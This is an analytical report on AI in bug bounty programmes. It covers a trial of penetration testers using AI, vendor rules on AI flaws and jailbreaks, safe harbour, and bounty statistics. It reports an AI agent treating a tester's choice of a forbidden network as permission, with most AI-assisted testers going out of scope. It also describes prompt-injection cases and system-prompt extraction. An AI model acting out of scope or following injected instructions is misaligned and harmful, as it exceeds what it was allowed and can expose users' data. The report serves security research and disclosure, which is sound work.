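A ranking based on reputation points rewards a large number of accepted reports, regardless of the money or effort spent on them. XBOW could scan thousands of websites at once and had built software to pick the most promising targets. Most of the 303 acknowledged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which need not pay anything. An individual who spends a month on one difficult flaw can't compete in such a ranking, even if that flaw matters more.

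Critics quoted in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* called XBOW's findings "surface material" and objected to comparing a company with individuals. XBOW's founder rejected the "surface material" label. Programme owners had rated about a third of the system's findings over 90 days as high or critical, which gives him some support, although a severe flaw can still be easy to find. The objection to the comparison was harder to dismiss, and HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced separate rankings for individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives".

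### A randomised trial of testers with and without AI

None of these tests measures how much AI helps a person. The best way to measure that is a randomised trial in which some researchers use AI and others work without it. No such trial appears to have been published for bounty hunters on live programmes, but *Beyond Automation* includes one with penetration testers.

The researchers recruited 40 testers, matched them in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Each tester had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network. Those with AI used the coding agent Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, and the others could not use any language model.

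| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per tester, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings per tester, median | 14 | 2 |
| High or critical findings per tester, mean | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Testers with findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claimed findings for reviewers to check | 411 | 139 |

The tester with AI found more in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 2,500 such trials. AI gave testers a large benefit in this setting, though the highest individual score went to someone working without it.

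AI also made more work for the people who checked the findings, because the total number of claims tripled. The number of claims they had to check for each valid finding hardly changed. Reviewers rejected about 26 per cent of the claims made with AI and 19 per cent of the others, so they checked roughly 1.3 claims per valid finding in the AI group and 1.2 in the other.

Going out of scope could be more serious on a live programme, where a researcher could lose safe harbour. In one case the agent suggested testing a forbidden network, the tester picked that option, and the agent treated the choice as permission. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the out-of-scope actions in the AI group, but such actions remained common when those four were excluded. Lin and colleagues saw no such behaviour from their agents, though someone monitored them throughout.

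AI seems to have made the testers' work more alike. Of the 13 AI users who got into the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. The group without AI found 16 flaws that no AI user found, including ten high-severity flaws and one critical one. On a bounty platform, researchers who rely on the same model may compete for the same bounties, which fits the rise in duplicate reports at HackerOne.

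The researchers also ran the agent once without a person. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average tester who used it, but never reached the internal network. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent needed a person to get further. One run is thin evidence for that, because 7 of the 20 testers with AI also failed to reach the network. An agent as capable alone as a tester with AI would fail about a third of the time.

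The trial used one network and one model, and paid a flat fee. Bounty hunters choose their own targets and earn nothing for a duplicate report, so the threefold gain in findings may not carry over to their income. There is less evidence on whether AI helps people repair flaws. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, in which each participant patches some flaws with a model and others without one. Hidden tests catch repairs that only appear to work.

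### Where capability stood in late 2026

*SoK* rates AI systems by how much they do without a person and how often their results prove correct. By November 2026, agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities in a given piece of software without human help, at what the review calls expert correctness. This means their results were correct about as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate was available. AI agents did much of the reading and scoring for the review, and two of its authors checked every step of the resulting timeline.

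The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of the flaws it reported and confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real. This rate does not measure how many flaws the model missed.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

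The advance in finding flaws is less certain. In May 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Epoch AI thinks the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which would save time in triage.

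Epoch AI also pointed to curl, where Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability, and suggested that earlier AI tools had already found whatever it could have found. That may be true of that scan, but curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, so many were still left to find.

Similar abilities have spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *SoK* puts these models about eight months behind closed ones on security benchmarks. In a comparison by Anthropic, the open-weight GLM 5.3 developed complete browser exploits in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. Restrictions on the most advanced models are therefore unlikely to hold down the number of reports to bounty programmes for long.

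Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) that early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 needed people to direct the models and check their results. This is compatible with the ratings in *SoK*, which mostly describe what an agent can do once someone has given it a target.

Repair is the least measured of these abilities. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. A year later, the best evidence of expert-level repair came from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners, where users reversed only 0.53 per cent of the fixes. But people usually reverse a fix because it has visibly broken something, so a patch that blocks one attack and leaves another route open, like those Heldt and colleagues found, could stay in place for years without anyone noticing.

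## What AI companies accept, exclude and pay for

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product needs to know whether the company accepts reports of that kind of flaw, whether it pays for them, and whether she could lose her account or be sued for her testing. Published rules should cover this, but many AI vendors have none, and most of the others never mention AI in theirs.

### How 264 AI vendors handle reports

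Piao and colleagues built their sample from nine AI-related categories in the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. Merging products from the same company left 264 vendors, all of which build products with substantial AI capabilities. Companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI didn't count. The sample includes the best-known developers, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but it is less informative about small firms that build a niche product on someone else's model.

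The researchers looked for each vendor's rules on the company's own site, through web searches, on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 vendors (36 per cent). They may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too. Another 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address, 16 per cent had a disclosure policy without payment, and 40 per cent ran a bug bounty programme.

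Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply AI models, the share was 48 per cent. The researchers sorted 422 passages from the 48 vendors' policies by theme. To check the sorting, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the labels were fairly reliable. One researcher then labelled the rest.

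Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how they handle AI reports |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept reports but don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel |

The proactive vendors fall into three groups. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, invite AI reports and explain what they are looking for. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists, usually without much explanation. The remaining eight, which then included OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

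"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last profile, because 96 of its 103 members are the vendors without a reporting channel. Only seven vendors refused AI reports outright, and one of those, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. The seven and the 46 proactive vendors total 53, five more than the 48 that supposedly mention AI, so the boundaries between the profiles are a little uncertain.

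A company may also fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The policy for Cursor, the AI coding tool, doesn't mention them, yet the company has fixed one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code through its agent. A researcher couldn't have known from the policy that the company would act on such a report.

### Which AI flaws vendors say they accept

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies listed each type of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table gives the main results. Model extraction means copying a model, or confidential details of how it is built.

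| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 1 of 7 (14%) |

The paper's introduction gives 17 per cent for hallucination. This appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

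At most ten of the 264 vendors, about 4 per cent, say that they accept prompt injection, and some 250 don't say either way, so the 71 per cent figure doesn't mean that most AI vendors accept it. The numbers are also so small that one company could move the acceptance rate for hallucination by 14 percentage points by changing its policy.

The 45 per cent figure for harmful output probably overstates how many vendors accept reports of offensive or dangerous text, because the category includes insecure output. Insecure output can be an ordinary security problem, such as a website running model-written code without checking it. Piao and colleagues say elsewhere that only 5 per cent of vendors accept content safety problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation.

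The order of the table still makes sense, because vendors accept a flaw most readily when they can describe it as a breach of something they already protect, such as customers' data or their own intellectual property. Their most common reasons for excluding a flaw are that the reporter has shown no real impact (eight vendors) and that the model is behaving as expected (seven). Five object that the behaviour can't be reproduced consistently, and two that it can't be patched.

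Public complaints about AI follow a different pattern. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their study, and 41 per cent of those entries involved discrimination, toxicity or misinformation. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it over-represents failures that journalists notice, and many of these incidents had no attacker. A company can therefore run a good bounty programme and learn very little from it about the harms most often in the news, though this doesn't prove that bounty programmes should cover them.

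Thirty-three programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for these as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a traditional one.

The policies described above date from August 2025 or earlier and were changing fast. Seven companies in the study changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. Some of the largest companies have changed theirs again since.

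### The current rules at four companies

The next table compares four programmes. The Google entry is based on SecurityWeek's account of the rules, the OpenAI entry on the company's launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), and the Anthropic entry on the company's public rules. The Microsoft entry describes the company's approach in 2025.

| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
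| Google, AI programme, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal model parameters, among others | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, and prompt injections that only affect content | The attack must fit one of the listed kinds of harm |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks and other content-rule bypasses without demonstrable harm | A prompt injection must work at least half the time |
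| Anthropic, public bug bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | The report must include a working proof of concept |
| Microsoft, AI bounty, 2025 | AI flaws with a security impact | Prompt injections without a security impact | A separate severity scale applies to AI flaws |

Google's programme grew out of its older abuse programme. Under Google's rules as of March 2025, the reward depended on an attack's impact and probability, up to $13,337 if both were high. The new programme sorts attacks into eight categories and products into three tiers. The top tier covers Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace products, such as email. A single panel now considers each report under both the security and the abuse rates and pays the higher one, so researchers no longer lose money by choosing the wrong label. Google says in its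 *VRP 2025 Year in Review* that its separate programme for the Chrome browser now also has reward categories for AI features.

OpenAI has changed its policy the most. Piao and colleagues quote its earlier view that model security issues don't suit bounty programmes because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now pays for some problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as an agent that takes a harmful action nobody asked for. OpenAI still considers whether a problem can be fixed when it falls outside the listed categories. It may pay for such a problem if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the reporter can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

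Anthropic closed its earlier disclosure programme in May 2026 and moved reporting to its new public bounty, according to its notice on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). It may close theoretical or false reports from scanners or AI as "not applicable", in which case the sender loses reputation points on HackerOne. Researchers may submit AI-written reports if they have validated the flaw.

Anthropic's rules also make users responsible for some risks. Claude Code, its coding agent, normally asks for permission before it changes a file. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, it can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a vulnerability, because the user chose the mode. It accepts reports of ways to run commands without the normal permission request, but it was already working on a general fix and warned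 that many of these reports would be closed as duplicates.

Microsoft updated its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to adjust how it rates and pays for flaws. It publishes severity ratings for common types of AI flaw, so researchers can estimate how it will judge a report.

### What the 50 per cent rule does

OpenAI's reproducibility rule avoids the trouble Google's staff had with flaws that appear only rarely. If an injection works half the time, someone who tries it five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once, which makes triage much quicker.

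The rule excludes some attacks that would do a lot of damage. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an AI browsing agent send the user's home address to an attacker in 30 per cent of attempts. If a thousand people's agents visit the page, the attacker gets about 300 addresses. The flaw falls short of OpenAI's threshold, although an ordinary web flaw that exposed 300 addresses would be well worth reporting.

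The threshold is also imprecise, because OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts count. If its staff try an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack that really works 40 per cent of the time will pass in about 37 per cent of tests, and one that works 60 per cent of the time will fail in about 17 per cent. More attempts would reduce both errors but take up more of the time the rule is meant to save.

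The same address leak might well earn a reward from Google, whose categories include leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval. Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection by name. The company accepts reports of flaws in code but excludes problems with "model content and responses", so a reward would probably depend on whether the researcher could trace the leak to a flaw in the software around the model, such as a missing permission check.

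### How much the companies pay

Google's highest standard reward for an AI flaw is $20,000, for one that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data through a top-tier product. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise it to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google pays up to $15,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data through a top- or middle-tier product.

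OpenAI pays much less for safety problems than for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum at $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear suggestions for fixing it. OpenAI had already raised the maximum for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*.

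Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI raised its maximum security bounty again in November 2026, to $172,000 with bonuses. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, gives the new basic rates as up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. The higher rate is the same as the 2025 ceiling, so the increase in the maximum seems to come entirely from the bonuses. Schock also says that rewards have quadrupled, but the article was written with AI help and relies on another news site. If that is right, the increase must apply to less exceptional flaws, which are the ones most researchers can hope to find.

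On these figures, a critical security flaw at OpenAI can earn a researcher four times the March maximum for a safety problem, so classification matters in borderline cases. A hijacked agent that leaks a user's files could plausibly count as either, and OpenAI says its two teams may move a report from one programme to the other.

### The argument over jailbreaks

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude jailbreaks from the public programmes in the table, though OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through invite-only programmes. In 2024, Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons why Google excluded jailbreaks: a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to define, and a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks.

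The point about the user's own session doesn't apply to dangerous instructions. A company could judge how harmful the instructions are from their content, using experts to check whether they are accurate and detailed. This would cost more than checking whether an account has changed.

Duplicate reports are mostly an administrative problem. A programme can reduce them by paying only for a new method that works across a fixed list of forbidden questions, instead of for every wording that gets one bad answer. Triage staff would still have to decide whether two methods are the same, but they would have far fewer reports to compare.

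A more serious objection is that the supply of jailbreaks may be unlimited, whereas a company that pays for a bug normally expects to have one fewer afterwards. Suppose a model has 10,000 working jailbreaks and the company pays $500 each for 100 of them. If each fix blocks only the reported jailbreak, the company has spent $50,000 and attackers still have 9,900. If each fix also blocks 50 similar ones, the company removes about half of them for the same money. The case for paying therefore depends on how well fixes generalise. Brown and Jaycox left that question open, and said Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, including how to rate their impact and recognise duplicates.

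Google also said in 2024 that it was still reassessing the exclusion because researchers kept asking for a wider scope. By October 2025 it had taken a firmer position, saying it didn't believe a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asking people to use each product's reporting function.

### The case for wider reporting

Longpre and colleagues argue for accepting a much wider range of reports. They say developers can't find every serious flaw in products that billions of people use in ways nobody planned for. Outside researchers and users can find more, but this helps only if they know where to send a report and it reaches everyone who needs it. The 12 reporting systems in their study belong to AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and the 49 experts came from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, HackerOne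 and Bugcrowd.

Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know which reporting channels existed. Some post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them before the developer has responded. OpenAI's reporting form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations.

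Only one of the 12 gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. A researcher may find that an image generator produces it, but possessing or sending such an image can be a crime whatever the motive. She therefore can't attach the output as evidence the way she would with any other flaw.

The strongest argument for a shared system is that some flaws affect several companies at once. A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on its competitors' models. When researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report such flaws, the answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form and rules. If a researcher reports to only one company, the others may not hear about the flaw until someone uses it against them.

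Applications built on another company's model raise a similar problem. If a shop's chatbot gives away private data, the cause could be in the shop's code or in the model, and the shop may not say whose model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such vendors forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which developer to contact.

Longpre and colleagues present FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. Reporters first state what kind of problem they have found, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory. The form produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or have the system send it to several developers and databases at once.

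FLARE-AI conflicts less with Google's position than it appears to. Brown and Jaycox explained why Google wouldn't pay for jailbreaks, while FLARE-AI is about receiving and sharing reports, with or without a reward. Jaycox is an author of both papers. When several companies share a flaw, a feedback button inside one company's product is clearly not an adequate substitute for this kind of reporting.

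A shared form could, however, add to the flood of reports. Someone could send a worthless report to five companies as easily as to one, and five triage teams would have to read it. Better-structured reports should take less time to check, but that won't help much if the number of reports grows faster than the checking time falls. The companies would probably need some of the limits that GitHub and Apple have introduced.

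### What safe harbour covers

Traditional safe harbour protects people who look for security flaws, but much AI testing looks for other problems, such as whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

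*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), concluded that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. OpenAI's 2024 rules offered partial protection by extending safe harbour to research on model behaviour that followed its policy, though the company generally paid nothing for the results. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 per cent of policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the rest. Overall, only about a fifth of the 264 vendors had such a clause.

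HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January. It covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safety measures. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over such research and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. According to HackerOne's help page, new programmes get the company's older safe harbour for security research by default, but the AI version applies only if the programme's owner turns it on.

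Turning on legal protection for researchers doesn't change a programme's scope. A company can promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it. Separating the two makes sense because many arguments against paying for jailbreaks, such as the difficulty of spotting duplicates, have nothing to do with whether a careful researcher deserves legal protection.

Promises of legal protection also differ in who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne recommends that a company shouldn't decide this alone, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's public rules promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, but only if it qualifies "in our sole determination". A company that sued careful researchers would soon stop receiving reports, so the risk of a lawsuit is probably small. But a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may still prefer a promise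 that doesn't depend on the company's judgement.

An AI company cannot promise researchers who follow its rules that other companies won't take action against them. An AI agent may connect to a calendar, shop or bank run by another business, and testing the agent can mean testing those services too. OpenAI requires anyone who tests such connections through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools, to follow the other companies' terms.

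### Account bans and confidentiality

For many researchers, a ban is a more realistic worry than a lawsuit, because a company can impose one immediately without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Jailbreak testers can't easily avoid this risk, because they have to send the same kinds of request as someone with bad intentions. A researcher who loses her account may be unable to repeat the test, measure how often the flaw appears or check whether a fix works. She also loses access to the model for her job if she uses it there.

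Anthropic's safe harbour clause covers legal action but doesn't mention accounts. The company asks participants in its public programme to register with a HackerOne email address and include their HackerOne name in each request, which should help its staff tell them apart from attackers. Jailbreaks are outside that programme, so someone who finds one can report it by email but has no similar way to identify themselves while testing.

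Companies also restrict what researchers may publish. Google asks for reasonable notice and pays only researchers who allow time for a fix, but Brown and Jaycox summarise its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic's public programme is stricter. Researchers must wait for the company's written confirmation before they tell anyone else about a flaw, though they may still report similar flaws to other organisations.

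Terms are strictest for programmes that deal with the most dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants in the company's invite-only jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they can't reveal a jailbreak outside it without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic can use and publish what they submit indefinitely. Academics who join therefore risk being unable to publish their own results.

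There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Participants look for ways to extract detailed information about biological threats, and a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. That company would need to know about it. But as the terms are written, a participant who discovers that her method works on a competitor's model would need Anthropic's permission to report it, even privately to the competitor.

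## Records of flaws found in AI systems

Researchers and companies publish details of only some of the flaws they find in AI products, so outsiders depend mostly on totals from HackerOne and Google. These totals show rapid growth from a low base, although flaws in AI systems still account for only a few per cent of all bounty money. The totals are much weaker evidence of whether AI products have become less secure.

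### What HackerOne counted

HackerOne's 2025 report compares the year to June 2025 with the year before, and HackerOne's 2026 report gives growth over two years. In both, a "valid AI report" seems to mean a confirmed report of a flaw in an AI system, whether or not the researcher used AI to find it. The table also includes a figure for programmes that HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave in her interview with Zorz.

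| What HackerOne measured | Period | Rise | Multiple of the starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | One year, to June 2025 | 210% | 3.1 |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | One year, to June 2025 | 339% | 4.39 |
| Programmes with AI in scope or a valid AI report | One year, to June 2025 | 270% | 3.7 |
| Prompt injection reports | One year, to June 2025 | 540% | 6.4 |
| Valid AI reports | Two years, to 2026 | 222% | 3.22 |
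| Programmes with AI assets in scope | Two years, to 2026 | 100% | 2 |
| System prompt leakage reports | Two years, to 2026 | 557% | 6.57 |
| Misinformation reports | Two years, to 2026 | 455% | 5.55 |
| Improper output handling reports | Two years, to 2026 | 264% | 3.64 |

HackerOne doesn't say how many valid AI reports there were, but its payments allow a rough estimate. SecurityBrief puts bounties for AI flaws in the 2025 report at more than $2.1 million, which is 2.6 per cent of the $81 million paid on the platform for all flaws. Programmes paid an average of about $950 for each of their 84,900 valid reports. At that average, the AI bounties would cover about 2,200 reports, or about 1,100 if AI reports earned twice as much.

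Rewards for AI flaws grew faster than reports, so the average reward per valid AI report must have risen by about 42 per cent (4.39 divided by 3.1). The average bounty across the platform rose by only 4 per cent. Companies may have raised their rates for AI flaws, researchers may have found more serious ones, or a larger share of reports may have gone to programmes that pay researchers rather than only thank them.

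### What the categories mean

HackerOne's 2025 report sorts AI flaws into ten categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Reports of prompt injection grew fastest, reports of AI systems disclosing sensitive information rose by 152 per cent, and reports in one category fell by 5 per cent. The three categories in the 2026 report come from a later version of the OWASP list.

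System prompt leakage occurs when a model reveals the instructions that its developer gave it before the user typed anything. The instructions for a shop's chatbot, for example, might limit it to discussing orders and forbid discounts above 10 per cent. Cloud Security Alliance's *3 vulnerabilities in generative ai systems and how penetration testing can help* explains that a user who obtains these instructions learns what the model may do and which restrictions to attack. A leak is serious if the instructions contain a password, but not if they only ask the model to be polite. These leaks are easy to look for, since a researcher can start by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions, and this may have contributed to the 557 per cent rise.

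Misinformation means false or misleading output that someone might believe, such as a chatbot's promise of a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Its presence in bounty records is surprising because few vendors say they accept reports of hallucinations. HackerOne doesn't explain what made these reports valid. Presumably, some of its customers accept problems that Google would want reported through a feedback button instead.

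Improper output handling means that other software uses what a model writes without checking it first. If a shop's website treats its chatbot's replies as web code, an attacker who gets the model to write a malicious script may be able to run it in another customer's browser. This is cross-site scripting, a flaw much older than chatbots. Triage staff could reasonably file it under AI or under cross-site scripting, and their choice changes the number of AI flaws recorded.

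HackerOne attributes 65 per cent of the 2025 rise to AI security, which includes prompt injection and model manipulation, and 35 per cent to AI safety, which includes ethical misuse and unreliable output. The safety share is surprisingly large, since very few vendors accept reports of content safety problems. A few large, wide-scope programmes could account for most of it.

The growth rates for single categories are hard to interpret without counts. A rise of 557 per cent could be from 10 reports to 66 or from 1,000 to 6,570. With one or two thousand AI reports a year in total, some of the ten categories must be small, and one active researcher could change their growth rates considerably.

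### Whether reports per programme fell

The 2025 figures suggest that the average programme received fewer valid AI reports than before. If the number of programmes with AI in scope grew to 3.7 times its old level and the number of reports to 3.1 times, reports per programme fell by about 16 per cent (3.1/3.7 = 0.84). This might mean that companies were opening AI products to researchers faster than researchers could test them.

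The calculation depends on what HackerOne means by a programme with AI in scope. HackerOne (2025) says in its press release that 1,121 programmes included AI in their scope, but its report gives the same number for programmes that either had AI in scope or received a valid AI report. The report's definition would include a company that never mentioned AI in its rules but accepted one report about its chatbot. The 270 per cent rise therefore reflects both how many programmes had AI in scope and how many others received valid AI reports.

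The apparent fall in reports per programme also depends on when programmes joined. A rise of 270 per cent to 1,121 means that about 303 programmes were open to AI reports a year earlier. If the other 818 joined at a steady rate, they were open for half the year on average, and the total comes to about 712 programme-years. That is 2.35 times the earlier figure, if all 303 had been open for the whole of the previous year. Reports per programme-year would then have risen by 32 per cent.

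Sprague's figures also point to a rise in reports per programme. She told Zorz that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years while valid AI reports rose by 222 per cent, an increase of about 61 per cent per programme (3.22/2 = 1.61). If her figures and those of 2025 counted programmes the same way, the number of programmes must have fallen by 46 per cent in the second year, which is hard to believe when companies were adding AI to so many products. The 16 per cent fall most likely results from how HackerOne counted programmes in 2025.

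### Whether growth stopped in the second year

The comparison between the 210 per cent rise in one year and the 222 per cent rise in two has a similar problem. If both start from the same figure, then for every 100 valid AI reports in the year to June 2024, there were 310 a year later and 322 the year after that. Reports would have risen by only 4 per cent in the second year.

The starting years probably match, because HackerOne's 2026 data cover July 2025 to June 2026 and the 2025 report used the year two years before that for comparison. The definitions probably differ, because HackerOne has changed its list of categories and its two figures for programmes are incompatible.

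The figures for prompt injection also suggest that HackerOne changed how it classifies reports. Reports of prompt injection rose by 540 per cent in the first year, but it isn't among the three categories that HackerOne highlights for the two-year period. The slowest-growing of those three rose by 264 per cent. If they were the fastest-growing categories, prompt injection reports must have fallen by at least 43 per cent in the second year. It seems more likely that HackerOne moved some of them to another category, since researchers often use an injected instruction to make a model reveal its system prompt. But HackerOne doesn't say that the three grew fastest, so this is only a clue.

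A wider definition could hide a lot of growth. Suppose the new definition covers 150 reports from the first year instead of 100, and 350 from the second instead of 310. A 222 per cent rise over two years then gives 483 reports in the third year, 38 per cent more than in the second. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with what HackerOne has published. HackerOne's figures support a rough tripling of valid AI reports since the year to June 2024, but they do not show that growth then stopped.

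### What Google paid

Google paid more than $17 million for flaws of all kinds in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024. According to news reports, about $890,000 of that, or roughly 5 per cent, was for AI flaws. This is about twice the share on HackerOne, which is unsurprising because Google develops its own models and puts them into most of its products.

The same news reports disagree about how much of the $890,000 came from the AI programme that Google launched in October 2025. The figure is $390,000 in heise online's *Google*, $350,000 in TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, and the full $890,000 in SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

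Google's review of the year doesn't give the programme's share, but its dates are strong evidence against SecurityWeek's version. In April, before the new programme existed, researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000 at a live hacking event in Tokyo devoted to AI. If the $890,000 includes those rewards, the new programme paid at most $490,000. Both of the lower figures are within that limit, and the review gives no basis for choosing between them.

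Another of Google's totals is hard to reconcile with these. OODA Loop reports that Google had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws in the two years before the October launch. But Brown and Jaycox count more than $50,000 in rewards up to December 2024, and adding the Tokyo event would bring the total above $450,000. Google may have left out some of the Tokyo money or approved it later. Rewards from its Mexico City event did grow after the first announcement, from $458,000 (Arghire, *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*) to $566,000 in Google's review.

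Google held four of these invite-only events in 2025. The last column of the table shows the average reward per report, counting any reports that earned nothing.

| Event | Main targets | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June | Cloud services | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | Not stated | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
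| Mexico City, October | AI, Android, cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

The AI event paid about as much per report as the events in Las Vegas and Mexico City, and less than half as much as the cloud event. It paid far more per report than Google did in its first year or so of AI bounties, when over 140 reports earned an average of roughly $360 each. In that period, about one AI report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's bounty programmes as a whole, even though AI reports were harder to reproduce.

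### Examples of individual flaws

The few flaws that are public in some detail have quite different causes. Two that the companies have fixed are a Microsoft flaw that leaked private data through an image link and a Cursor flaw that let an attacker run code. Both began with a prompt injection, but it did harm because the software around the model provided a way to send data out or run commands.

Another flaw let an attacker open smart shutters and turn off the lights in a victim's home by placing instructions for an AI assistant in a Google Calendar event, according to OODA Loop. An assistant that could read the calendar but not control the house would have been open to the same injected text, but the worst result might have been a strange answer.

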